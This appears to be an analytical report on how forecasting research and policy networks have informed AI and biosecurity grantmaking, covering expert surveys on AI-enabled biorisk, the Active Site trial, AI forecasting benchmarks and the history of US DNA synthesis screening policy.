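*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about AI and biological weapons. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually from geopolitical tournaments.

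Everyone estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then made conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens. The institute asked about 13 capabilities that AI models might gain, and about safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI models match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
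| AI models enable half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

In the last row's scenario, AI companies keep their most capable models closed, so that users can't download them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Major economies also require DNA synthesis screening. By the median expert's estimates, these safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

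A grantmaker could use these figures to estimate the value of a campaign for the safeguards. Lowering the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. A campaign that made adoption of the safeguards one percentage point more likely would therefore prevent at least 8.5 expected deaths for each year they lasted, if AI models really had become this helpful to non-experts. If a typical epidemic of this kind killed ten million people, the campaign would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. The forecasts provide an estimate of the reduction in risk, which the grantmaker would otherwise have to guess, but the campaign's value depends just as much on the size of the epidemic.

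The 0.4% estimate is for DNA screening and better protection for AI models together, so the grantmaker can't use it to choose between them.

Most respondents expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio then compared AI models with teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best of five teams in April 2025. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. A second ability, giving good answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

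Forecasting and biosecurity expertise seem to have complemented each other here. The forecasts gave the institute a reason to compare AI models with teams, because the experts thought that an AI model matching the best team would make an epidemic five times as likely. The comparison showed that the respondents' predicted dates were at least five years too late. Open Philanthropy's $37,000 grant to SecureBio may have paid for the comparison.

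The comparison also made the 0.3% estimate look out of date. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI models have a certain ability, can't think the ability is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This is only roughly true of a group's medians, which may come from different people. Once the ability had arrived, a consistent respondent should have raised their overall estimate to about 1.5%.

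### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Those estimates are hard to check. A 2028 without an epidemic would be almost as likely if the risk were 1.5% as if it were 0.3%. The Active Site trial, by contrast, gave forecasters a question with a clear answer.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many beginners would complete all three core tasks.

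| Median forecast | Internet alone | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' median forecasts were the most accurate, the virologists' were the least accurate, and the biosecurity experts' fell between them. Of the 15 most accurate respondents across 12 questions, 10 were superforecasters, 5 were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

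But the groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The clearest difference was between virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for beginners with AI models, with a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. When the team resampled the answers, the groups came out in the same order in more than 75% of the samples. Superforecasters were probably better at this task, but one trial can't establish that.

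Superforecasters also seem to have been better than virologists at predicting how often beginners would succeed without AI, but not at predicting how much AI would help. Judging by the difference between their two medians, the superforecasters expected AI models to add 8 percentage points to the success rate, while virologists expected 10. Both groups were wrong by about the same amount, since the people with AI models did no better. The groups differed much more on the success rate without AI. The virologists' estimate of 30% was more than four times the true rate, perhaps because they usually work with students who have chosen the subject and have someone to teach them.

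Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the results. They estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense because beginners with chatbots are only one of several possible causes of such an outbreak.

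At first, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, 200 times as high. The range was much narrower in the second survey. The narrower range could help a funder as much as the fall in the median, although the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and people sometimes converge on a wrong answer.

The survey can also help a funder decide whether to pay for another trial. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI models and 5% without them. The median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, or to 1.3% if half of the beginners succeeded. A $1.9 million trial could easily be worth repeating if its result might more than double the estimated risk. But the respondents didn't expect such a high success rate. Their median forecast for beginners with AI models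 was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

The experts in the 2025 study thought the risk would be 1.5% if AI models matched the best team of virologists. Models had done that by April 2025, before the institute began work on the trial survey in August. Yet the median in the first round of that survey was still 0.3%, even though the question covered a wider range of disasters. Many respondents may not have heard about o3's result, or may have decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed. The two surveys may also have reached different people. Even so, a funder should be careful about planning its spending around what experts say they would believe later.

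### Underestimating AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how accurate the forecasts were. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions.

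| What AI models achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely things do happen, and the four outcomes aren't independent, because they all reflect how fast AI improved in general. The forecasts' errors are therefore more like one large mistake than four separate ones. But that mistake was about the speed of AI progress, which is what an AI funder most needs to know.

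Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter that new models are reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts predicted, and that experts have recently predicted the pace more accurately than superforecasters have.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.6 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Their mistakes about AI therefore didn't come from a general doubt about new technology.

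Superforecasters, however, expected less change than experts in both the tournament's technology questions and the Active Site trial. This made them more accurate about carbon capture and about beginners in a laboratory, but less accurate about AI models. Much of their apparent skill on these questions may be a tendency to expect less to happen. If so, a funder could get some of the benefit without consulting superforecasters, by asking what would happen if nothing changed.

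The tournament gives some support to this suspicion. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts raised accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

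People's accuracy on these short-term questions was also almost unrelated to their views about long-term risks, so a funder can't settle an argument about whether AI will cause human extinction by asking who has the best forecasting record so far.

People who follow AI closely have sometimes done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best AI results would be at the end of 2025. Most of them reported professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

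| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

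The AI specialists were nearly right about two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Their forecasts looked only about a year ahead, while the tournament's looked up to three, so the comparison makes them look better than it should. They were much less accurate about effects outside the benchmarks. They expected about half the revenue the companies earned, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so the question was partly about how the company would judge its own models.

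Forecasting skill seems to help an AI funder most by providing useful methods. A good forecaster can turn a vague worry into a question with a definite answer, check how often similar things have happened before, and combine the estimates of people who disagree. These habits are useful when the past is a good guide, as it was for beginners learning laboratory work. When AI models improve much faster than past experience suggests, the forecaster also needs help from someone who knows why. A funder would probably do best to have forecasters write the questions and collect the answers, and to include AI researchers among the people answering.

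### The dispute over results

The critic who started the EA Forum's 2026 debate on forecasting argued that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on it without visible results. The critic had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, and so had little to gain from the argument. The critic thought that supporters of forecasting had a tool they liked and kept looking for problems to solve with it. The critic also argued that if forecasts were improving decisions, donors would spend most of their money on teams that answer important questions, but much of it has gone to platforms and software.

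Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the institute's impact is confidential. The institute has shared details with its funders so that they can judge its impact. He writes that it has informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable models need and has advised senior US national security officials. The institute has also done research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to guide its grants.

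This may all be true, and companies and governments do often keep such advice private. But Rosenberg's job depends on forecasting grants, and outsiders can't check whether the advice changed a decision or only confirmed one already made.

Other researchers have used the institute's work. Large reports on AI for policymakers cite it, and *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* acknowledges the institute's help with a forecasting survey. This is better evidence than a confidential example, though a citation doesn't show that anyone acted on the forecast.

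One commenter doubted that influence on AI companies would be good. Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which the commenter considered absurdly low, and a company that trusted them might adopt weaker safeguards. The institute answered that its work for companies has mostly dealt with biological and cybersecurity risks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. That partly addresses the concern, but the two groups can agree and still be wrong. Both expected that AI models wouldn't match the best virologists until after 2030.

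Rosenberg's best public example is Open Philanthropy's late 2023 call for proposals to build harder benchmarks for AI agents. Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants through the call by July 2024. Rosenberg says the tournament partly inspired the call, and the call itself cites the tournament as part of its motivation.

Tournament participants who disagreed about the danger of AI mostly agreed about how quickly scores on existing benchmarks would improve, so seeing the scores they expected would give neither side a reason to change its mind. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tests of realistic and important tasks, on which a high score would worry skeptics and a low score would reassure people who expected a catastrophe soon. It also mentioned early evidence, from a later project with skeptical and worried experts, that such tests could change minds.

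In this case, forecasting research seems to have improved AI grantmaking even though the forecasts were wrong. The tournament was useful because it showed what people disagreed about. Still, many AI researchers were already complaining about existing benchmarks, so Open Philanthropy might have funded better ones anyway.

The call is also a rare public example of a forecasting specialist on the funder's own staff helping with AI grants. Javier Prieto suggested ideas and investigated possible grants, while Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw research to clarify the risks from AI, wrote most of the text. Prieto had written a 2022 report on the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's internal forecasts and soon afterwards became one of two full-time members of its forecasting program.

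But the separate program didn't exist yet when the call opened. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) explains that the AI governance team had been handling the forecasting grants, and Prieto came from that team. The example is therefore good evidence that an AI program benefits from someone who understands forecasting, but it does little to show that this person needs to work in a different program.

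### The Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy announced in February 2024 that forecasting was now an official program. Benjamin Tereick had joined the previous August to lead it. Tereick and Prieto also ran the organization's internal forecasting and provided forecasts to other staff, so the program was meant to help colleagues directly as well as make grants.

By mid-2025, Open Philanthropy counted 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million. The Forecasting Research Institute was one of the main recipients. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists two grants to it totaling about $10.1 million over three years, for work on forecasting methods, estimates of existential risk and early warning signs.

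Open Philanthropy's AI program was also funding forecasting at the same time, through the call for better benchmarks, so the boundary between the two programs was never very firm. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* describes a $100,000 grant for a test of how well AI models forecast. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* describes a $532,400 grant to a forecasting platform to run contests between AI models and people.

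Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning in its Forecasting Fund's last call for proposals. It stopped accepting applications in early February 2026 and announced on February 25 that it was winding down the fund. It promised to keep evaluating the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer than planned.

The fund closed on March 30, and Coefficient Giving moved its key forecasting grants to its AI fund and other funds. It hasn't said why, so we can't tell from the closure whether its leaders agree with the critic, wanted to save staff time, or thought forecasting would work better inside the programs that use it.

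Coefficient Giving still funds research on where AI is going. It renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million, more than one and a half times the total its forecasting program had granted by mid-2025. Epoch is expanding its work on benchmarks and the economics of AI. Rosenberg thinks forecasting research should be judged alongside measurement work like Epoch's, as a small part of an AI portfolio.

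### AI systems that forecast

AI may soon do the most basic forecasting task, putting an accurate probability on a clear question, for very little money. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between a forecast and what happened. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

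The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress. A model released in October 2024 scored 0.117, and a year later another scored 0.102 (lower is better). If the trend continued, AI systems would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

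AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were close enough to superforecasters that the difference could be due to chance. The best system, Cassi AI's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models.

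The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on an estimate of how they would have done on newer questions. The institute notes that this is an important weakness. The estimate becomes less reliable every month, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has more objections. In *Not So Fast*, it says that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. Professional forecasters were also still beating AI systems in the quarterly competitions on Metaculus, the platform that held the contests between AI models and people. Good Judgment would lose business if companies could get equally good forecasts from software, but its point about teams is fair.

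The AI systems may also have had help from other forecasters. About half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms, and the systems can see the current market price or crowd forecast. Good Judgment notes that one older model's answers followed those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that clearly beat the price on these questions. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median, so the objection applies to the superforecasters as well.

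It may not matter much to a funder if AI systems are slightly less accurate than the best human forecasters. An AI safety grantmaker with 40 proposals could ask a system how likely each project is to reach its first milestone, a question far too small for a panel of superforecasters. Coefficient Giving wrote in its last forecasting call that AI would probably soon match or outperform top superforecasters, which would make forecasts cheaper and faster to get. If that happens, a funder that keeps a forecasting team mainly to produce probabilities will have less reason to do so.

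Other parts of the work will be harder to automate, or at least harder to check. ForecastBench can score an AI system because its questions are resolved within weeks or months, but many of the most important questions in AI risk will never be resolved. For example, if companies and governments adopt the safeguards in the 2025 study, nobody will find out how likely an epidemic would have been without them. An AI system could forecast interest rates and elections well and still repeat the superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress, and its benchmark score might not show this.

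Someone also has to choose questions whose answers would change a grant. The question about matching the best team of virologists was a good one because the experts thought it mattered a lot and SecureBio could test it. To think of these questions, a forecaster needs to know what the AI program is deciding and what biologists can measure, which is easier for someone who works with both every week.

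## What policy expertise and networks have contributed to AI risk work

A virology test or an accurate forecast makes people safer only if a company or a government acts on it, and policy specialists know how to bring that about. Some of their knowledge applies to any risk, such as how a bill gets through a committee or how an agency attaches conditions to its research grants, and a funder can probably reuse it for AI. The rest concerns a single subject, such as which officials handle the rules on buying DNA and whether the companies that sell DNA would fight a new rule. A funder can reuse that knowledge only where one policy deals with both AI and biological risks.

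### A fellowship for AI and biosecurity

In 2021 Open Philanthropy set out to bring more people into US policy work on the long-term risks it cared about, "especially in AI and biosecurity". *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* announced a program that offered training, mentorship, and help finding a full-time placement in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank.

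The first 15 fellows trained together for ten weeks, and all found a host. One of them, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, had worked on health policy at the National Academies and joined the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University. The fellowship cost $2,869,940 that year, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of the hosts. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under both biosecurity and AI, so the two programs shared a project in this case.

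The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, then took over this kind of work. Its staff started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy before setting up their own organization. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy initially gave Horizon $2.9 million. Horizon places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies for up to two years. Its 2025 group of 27 was its largest until then. Horizon, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), says its programs helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years.

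Over 90% of former Horizon fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Horizon's 2026 call for applicants, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The figure is self-reported and has no comparison group. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want a policy career, and Horizon picks the most promising of them, so many would probably have found such jobs anyway. The figure also doesn't measure whether the fellows improved government decisions.

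Putting both subjects in one fellowship saves money because a biologist and a computer scientist can take the same class on how Congress works. In the terms used earlier, this is an economy of scope. The two subjects are complements only if the AI fellows do better because the biosecurity fellows are there. That could easily happen if, for example, an AI fellow whose senator has to vote on a bill about DNA orders calls a biologist from the same class. But nobody seems to have published an example.

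Even if such calls are common, Horizon now makes them possible, and a grantmaker with no biosecurity program could fund Horizon just as well. But Open Philanthropy had to start the fellowship before Horizon existed, and knowing people in both fields must have made it easier to choose fellows and find hosts.

### Jason Matheny's career

Jason Matheny, who became president of the research organization RAND in July 2022, has worked on biosecurity, forecasting and AI policy. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) describes how he was working on HIV prevention in India when scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from scratch. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now seemed that someone would eventually be able to rebuild that virus too. He turned to the risks of biotechnology and later joined IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence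 services, to work on detecting biological weapons.

At IARPA he also oversaw the research that first identified superforecasters, an experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people forecast world events. He became the agency's director in 2015. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that works on AI and other technologies, and in 2021 he joined the White House to lead policy on technology and national security. When he testified to the House intelligence committee in February 2023, he chose to discuss two threats, synthetic biology and AI (RAND, 2023).

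Open Philanthropy paid for much of the later work. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. After Matheny moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy recommended a $14 million gift for him to spend at his discretion, and he chose to fund biosecurity research and training. Open Philanthropy credits the recommendation to Snyder-Beattie, its biosecurity lead.

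Matheny's career shows that one person can bring knowledge of biology, forecasting and government to AI policy, but not how often this happens or whether the biology helped. Someone with his ability might have reached the same position after starting in economics. We also know about him because he succeeded, and many other biosecurity specialists may have tried to move into AI policy and had little effect.

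Matheny also learned what he knew in universities and government, not in a philanthropic grant program. His case is therefore better evidence for the value of a funder's contacts than for the value of its in-house specialists. Open Philanthropy had watched him build CSET before it trusted him with $14 million for biosecurity, so a relationship formed largely through work on AI and other technologies may have led to a good biosecurity grant. That would be a benefit of having both programs. But Matheny was already well known. He had run a federal agency, and RAND's trustees had picked him from more than 200 candidates. A funder's private knowledge should matter much more for people like the early organizers of MATS, whom few others could vouch for.

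### How DNA screening became US policy

The two kinds of policy work overlap most in DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. Screening began long before people worried about chatbots. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes it as a response to events such as the synthetic poliovirus of 2002. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company to order a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. That December, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended allowing federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen, but officials settled for voluntary guidance.

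| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | Federal advisers recommend tying research money to screening |
| October 2010 | The health department issues voluntary guidance |
| October 13, 2023 | The health department publishes broader guidance, still voluntary |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden's order on AI tells agencies to make screening a condition of research funding |
| April 2024 | The White House publishes a framework for doing so, due to take effect a year later |
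| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the AI order |
| May 2025 | Trump's order on biological research demands a new framework within 90 days |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan supports screening |
| November 5, 2026 | The White House issues the new policy |
| October 2027 | The new policy takes full effect |

The AI order gave screening some force for the first time, because most American biologists depend on federal money. The White House science office (OSTP) presented its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI. But companies only had to declare that they complied. The order also required two agencies to write technical standards and develop ways to test the screening, and neither had finished when Trump revoked the order.

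The 2026 policy is much stricter. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes its requirements. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and try to trick the suppliers. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that approved software hasn't authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation may count against their whole university.

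The policy doesn't cover people who use private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and someone planning an attack would presumably not seek it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, and large American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that covers the entire market. A later president could also weaken the policy, and NIST can carry out its role only if it is funded.

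### Whether AI or biosecurity groups moved it

Biosecurity specialists supplied most of the content, so nobody working on AI had to invent gene synthesis screening. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* explains that the AI order built on guidance the health department had published 17 days earlier. The order's main requirement was close to what the biosecurity advisers had recommended 17 years before. The health department had spent years on its guidance. A White House review began in 2018 and lapsed, the department asked for public comments in 2020, and it published a draft in 2022.

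But in all that time, the biosecurity specialists hadn't managed to make screening a condition of federal funding, which the AI order did at once. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. They explain the change with political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policies change when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favorable politics come together. AI made the problem more urgent, as did the coronavirus pandemic and new reports from US intelligence agencies that other countries had biological weapons programs. The DNA industry's support helped make the politics favorable.

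AI was probably a smaller part of this than one would guess from the 2023 order. Only four of the 18 federal actions have AI in their titles, and three of the 18, including a national biodefense strategy, came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Titles are a crude measure, though, since the 2024 framework doesn't have AI in its title but wouldn't have existed in that form without the AI order.

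Advice to the White House in 2025 doesn't settle the question either. A consortium of engineering biologists recommended that outside assessors test whether companies can detect dangerous sequences (Mackelprang 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, also wanted outside assessors, and suggested that they try to fool companies with disguised sequences and false customers (ARI 2025, *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*). The final policy includes government testing along these lines. Since both groups made similar recommendations, we can't tell which of them officials listened to, if either.

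The two kinds of work were most plausibly complements in 2023. The new guidance would probably have stayed voluntary for longer without the concern about AI, and it gave officials writing the AI order a detailed plan they would otherwise have lacked for dealing with their worry about biology. This is a better argument for biosecurity policy expertise than the fellowship or Matheny's career, because we can see what each kind of work added.

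Policy specialists could also have used the same contacts for biosecurity and AI. Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the White House about biological risks from AI in October 2022 and introduced a screening bill nine months later. A specialist who got to know her staff through one subject could have called them about the other.

Tying screening to AI also made it vulnerable. When Trump revoked the AI order, the screening framework lost the authority behind it, although few people in either party had objected to screening itself. The order that revived the framework four months later was mainly about dangerous biological research. In that sense biosecurity policy became a substitute for AI policy, since it mattered so much only after the AI order was revoked. Advocates who knew only the politics of AI might have had no contacts in an administration that disliked Biden's AI rules, whereas biosecurity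 advocates could present screening as part of the response to risky research.

Biosecurity and AI policy have since come together again. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biology that also calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with Nobel laureates, national security experts and DNA companies asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organize the letter (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI companies gave up little by signing, since DNA companies would do the screening, but DNA companies signed too.

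We can't tell from this how much credit Coefficient Giving deserves. The foundation that helped organize the letter has hosted Horizon fellows. Former fellows have also worked for the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which recommended screening in 2025. Horizon doesn't say whether they had anything to do with the recommendation, and screening had so many other supporters that the commission might well have recommended it without the fellows.

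### One funder behind the evidence and the policy staff

Some people are suspicious of these connections. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article warned that this network was pushing fears of an "AI apocalypse" to the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the funder. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic makes the concern about benefiting AI companies hard to dismiss.

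The AI researcher Deborah Raji made that concern more specific, arguing that if the government required a license to build advanced AI, only a few companies could meet the conditions, and the rule would entrench them. Raji's criticism appears in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a retelling of the Politico article in The New American, a very conservative magazine. Mehta and Hopkins see a similar danger in screening, because large DNA companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

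The objection also applies to the evidence. Open Philanthropy supported SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute, and also paid for people who advise officials. An official who hears the same warning from all of them may think three independent groups reached the same conclusion.

The size of the mistake depends on how independent the groups are. To take invented numbers, suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a danger is serious, and each group would call it serious 80% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it isn't.

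| How the three groups reach their view | Official's confidence after all three agree |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 89% |
| Half the time they all repeat one shared judgment | 74% |
| They always repeat one shared judgment | 67% |

In the last case, the second and third groups add nothing. This can happen without dishonesty, because a funder naturally supports people who think a danger is worth studying, those people read each other's work, and a group that finds little danger has less reason to ask for another grant.

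Epstein and colleagues describe skeptics who argued around 2010 that cheap DNA and published sequences hadn't added much to the biological threat, because making a virus still took practical skill. Members of Congress have had doubts about AI too. Representative Ted Lieu once said that AI had "freaked out" even him, but by 2024 he wanted to know exactly what harm a law on advanced models would prevent, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. The Active Site trial found no clear benefit from AI models on its main measure, which gave the skeptics some support, at least about beginners in 2025.

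### How good the replies are

Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert in a Fortune newsletter, which seems unfair because Open Philanthropy had named its first fellows on its website, along with their hosts and the cost. This disclosure helps people discount shared views, but it doesn't make those views independent. A staff member reading a fellow's memo may also never look at a funder's website, and someone who does will learn only that they should be cautious.

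Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that Horizon was a separate organization and that the funder had no say in choosing, training or placing its fellows. That is a better answer, since it means no grantmaker picks the person who advises a senator. But Horizon began inside Open Philanthropy's fellowship and initially depended on its money. Such a new organization would know its main funder's priorities without being told.

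At least one case weakens the charge about government salaries. Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, joined the Biden administration while Georgetown University kept paying him. According to the Washington Examiner's own documents, the federal government reimbursed the university every month under a program for bringing in outside experts. So taxpayers paid for that work, although CSET had depended on Open Philanthropy.

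Having other funders is a stronger reply to concerns about a funder's influence. The Active Site trial had three funders besides Coefficient Giving. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose AI company backers might prefer a finding that their models are harmless. Still, several funders with different interests are more reassuring than any one of them alone. CSET couldn't make this argument in its first years, when nearly all its money came from one source.

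Unwelcome results may be the best evidence that a funder isn't paying for the conclusions it wants. Open Philanthropy was a main funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, yet the median superforecaster in the institute's 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, far below what many people in AI safety believe. Such a finding deserves extra weight. Suppose a slanted study has a 95% chance of finding a danger serious if it is, and a 70% chance if it isn't. An official who thought the danger 50% likely to be serious should raise that estimate only to 58% if the study finds it serious, but lower it to 14% if it doesn't. The same negative finding from one of the unslanted groups in the earlier example would lower the estimate only to 25%.

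This works only if researchers publish unwelcome results as readily as welcome ones. Active Site's team registered its main measure in advance, which makes a disappointing result hard to hide. The Forecasting Research Institute's confidential advice to companies has no such safeguard.

The network also faced powerful opponents. By 2024, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were backing a campaign against strict AI rules, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order. So the claim that the network "took over" Washington was exaggerated. But opposition from rival lobbyists doesn't make either side's studies more reliable.

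For DNA screening, the best reply to this objection is that people with no loyalty to the network also wanted it. The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order and then wrote a stricter screening policy than the one it replaced. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill together. Screening is also useful against people who have never used an AI model, so there would still be a case for it if the AI studies turned out to be wrong. The objection is considerably stronger for a licensing system for AI models, because the case for licensing would depend much more on contested evidence about those models.

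Even so, it is hard to find research on screening by people with no ties to the network. Epstein and colleagues work at RAND, which received the $14 million gift for biosecurity. Mehta and Hopkins work at the Johns Hopkins center that hosted one of Open Philanthropy's first fellows. Their judgments about how urgent screening is therefore aren't fully independent of the funder's, though nothing suggests that these ties distorted their accounts, and most of what they report is on the public record.

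This weakens one of the better arguments for running several programs together, which is that tests of AI models and rules requiring action on the results are more valuable together than apart. If officials discount a test because the same donor pays the people recommending the rule, combining the two adds less value. A funder could reduce the problem by having donors with different interests pay for the most important trials and by requiring researchers to publish whatever they find, but it would then have less control over what the trials study.

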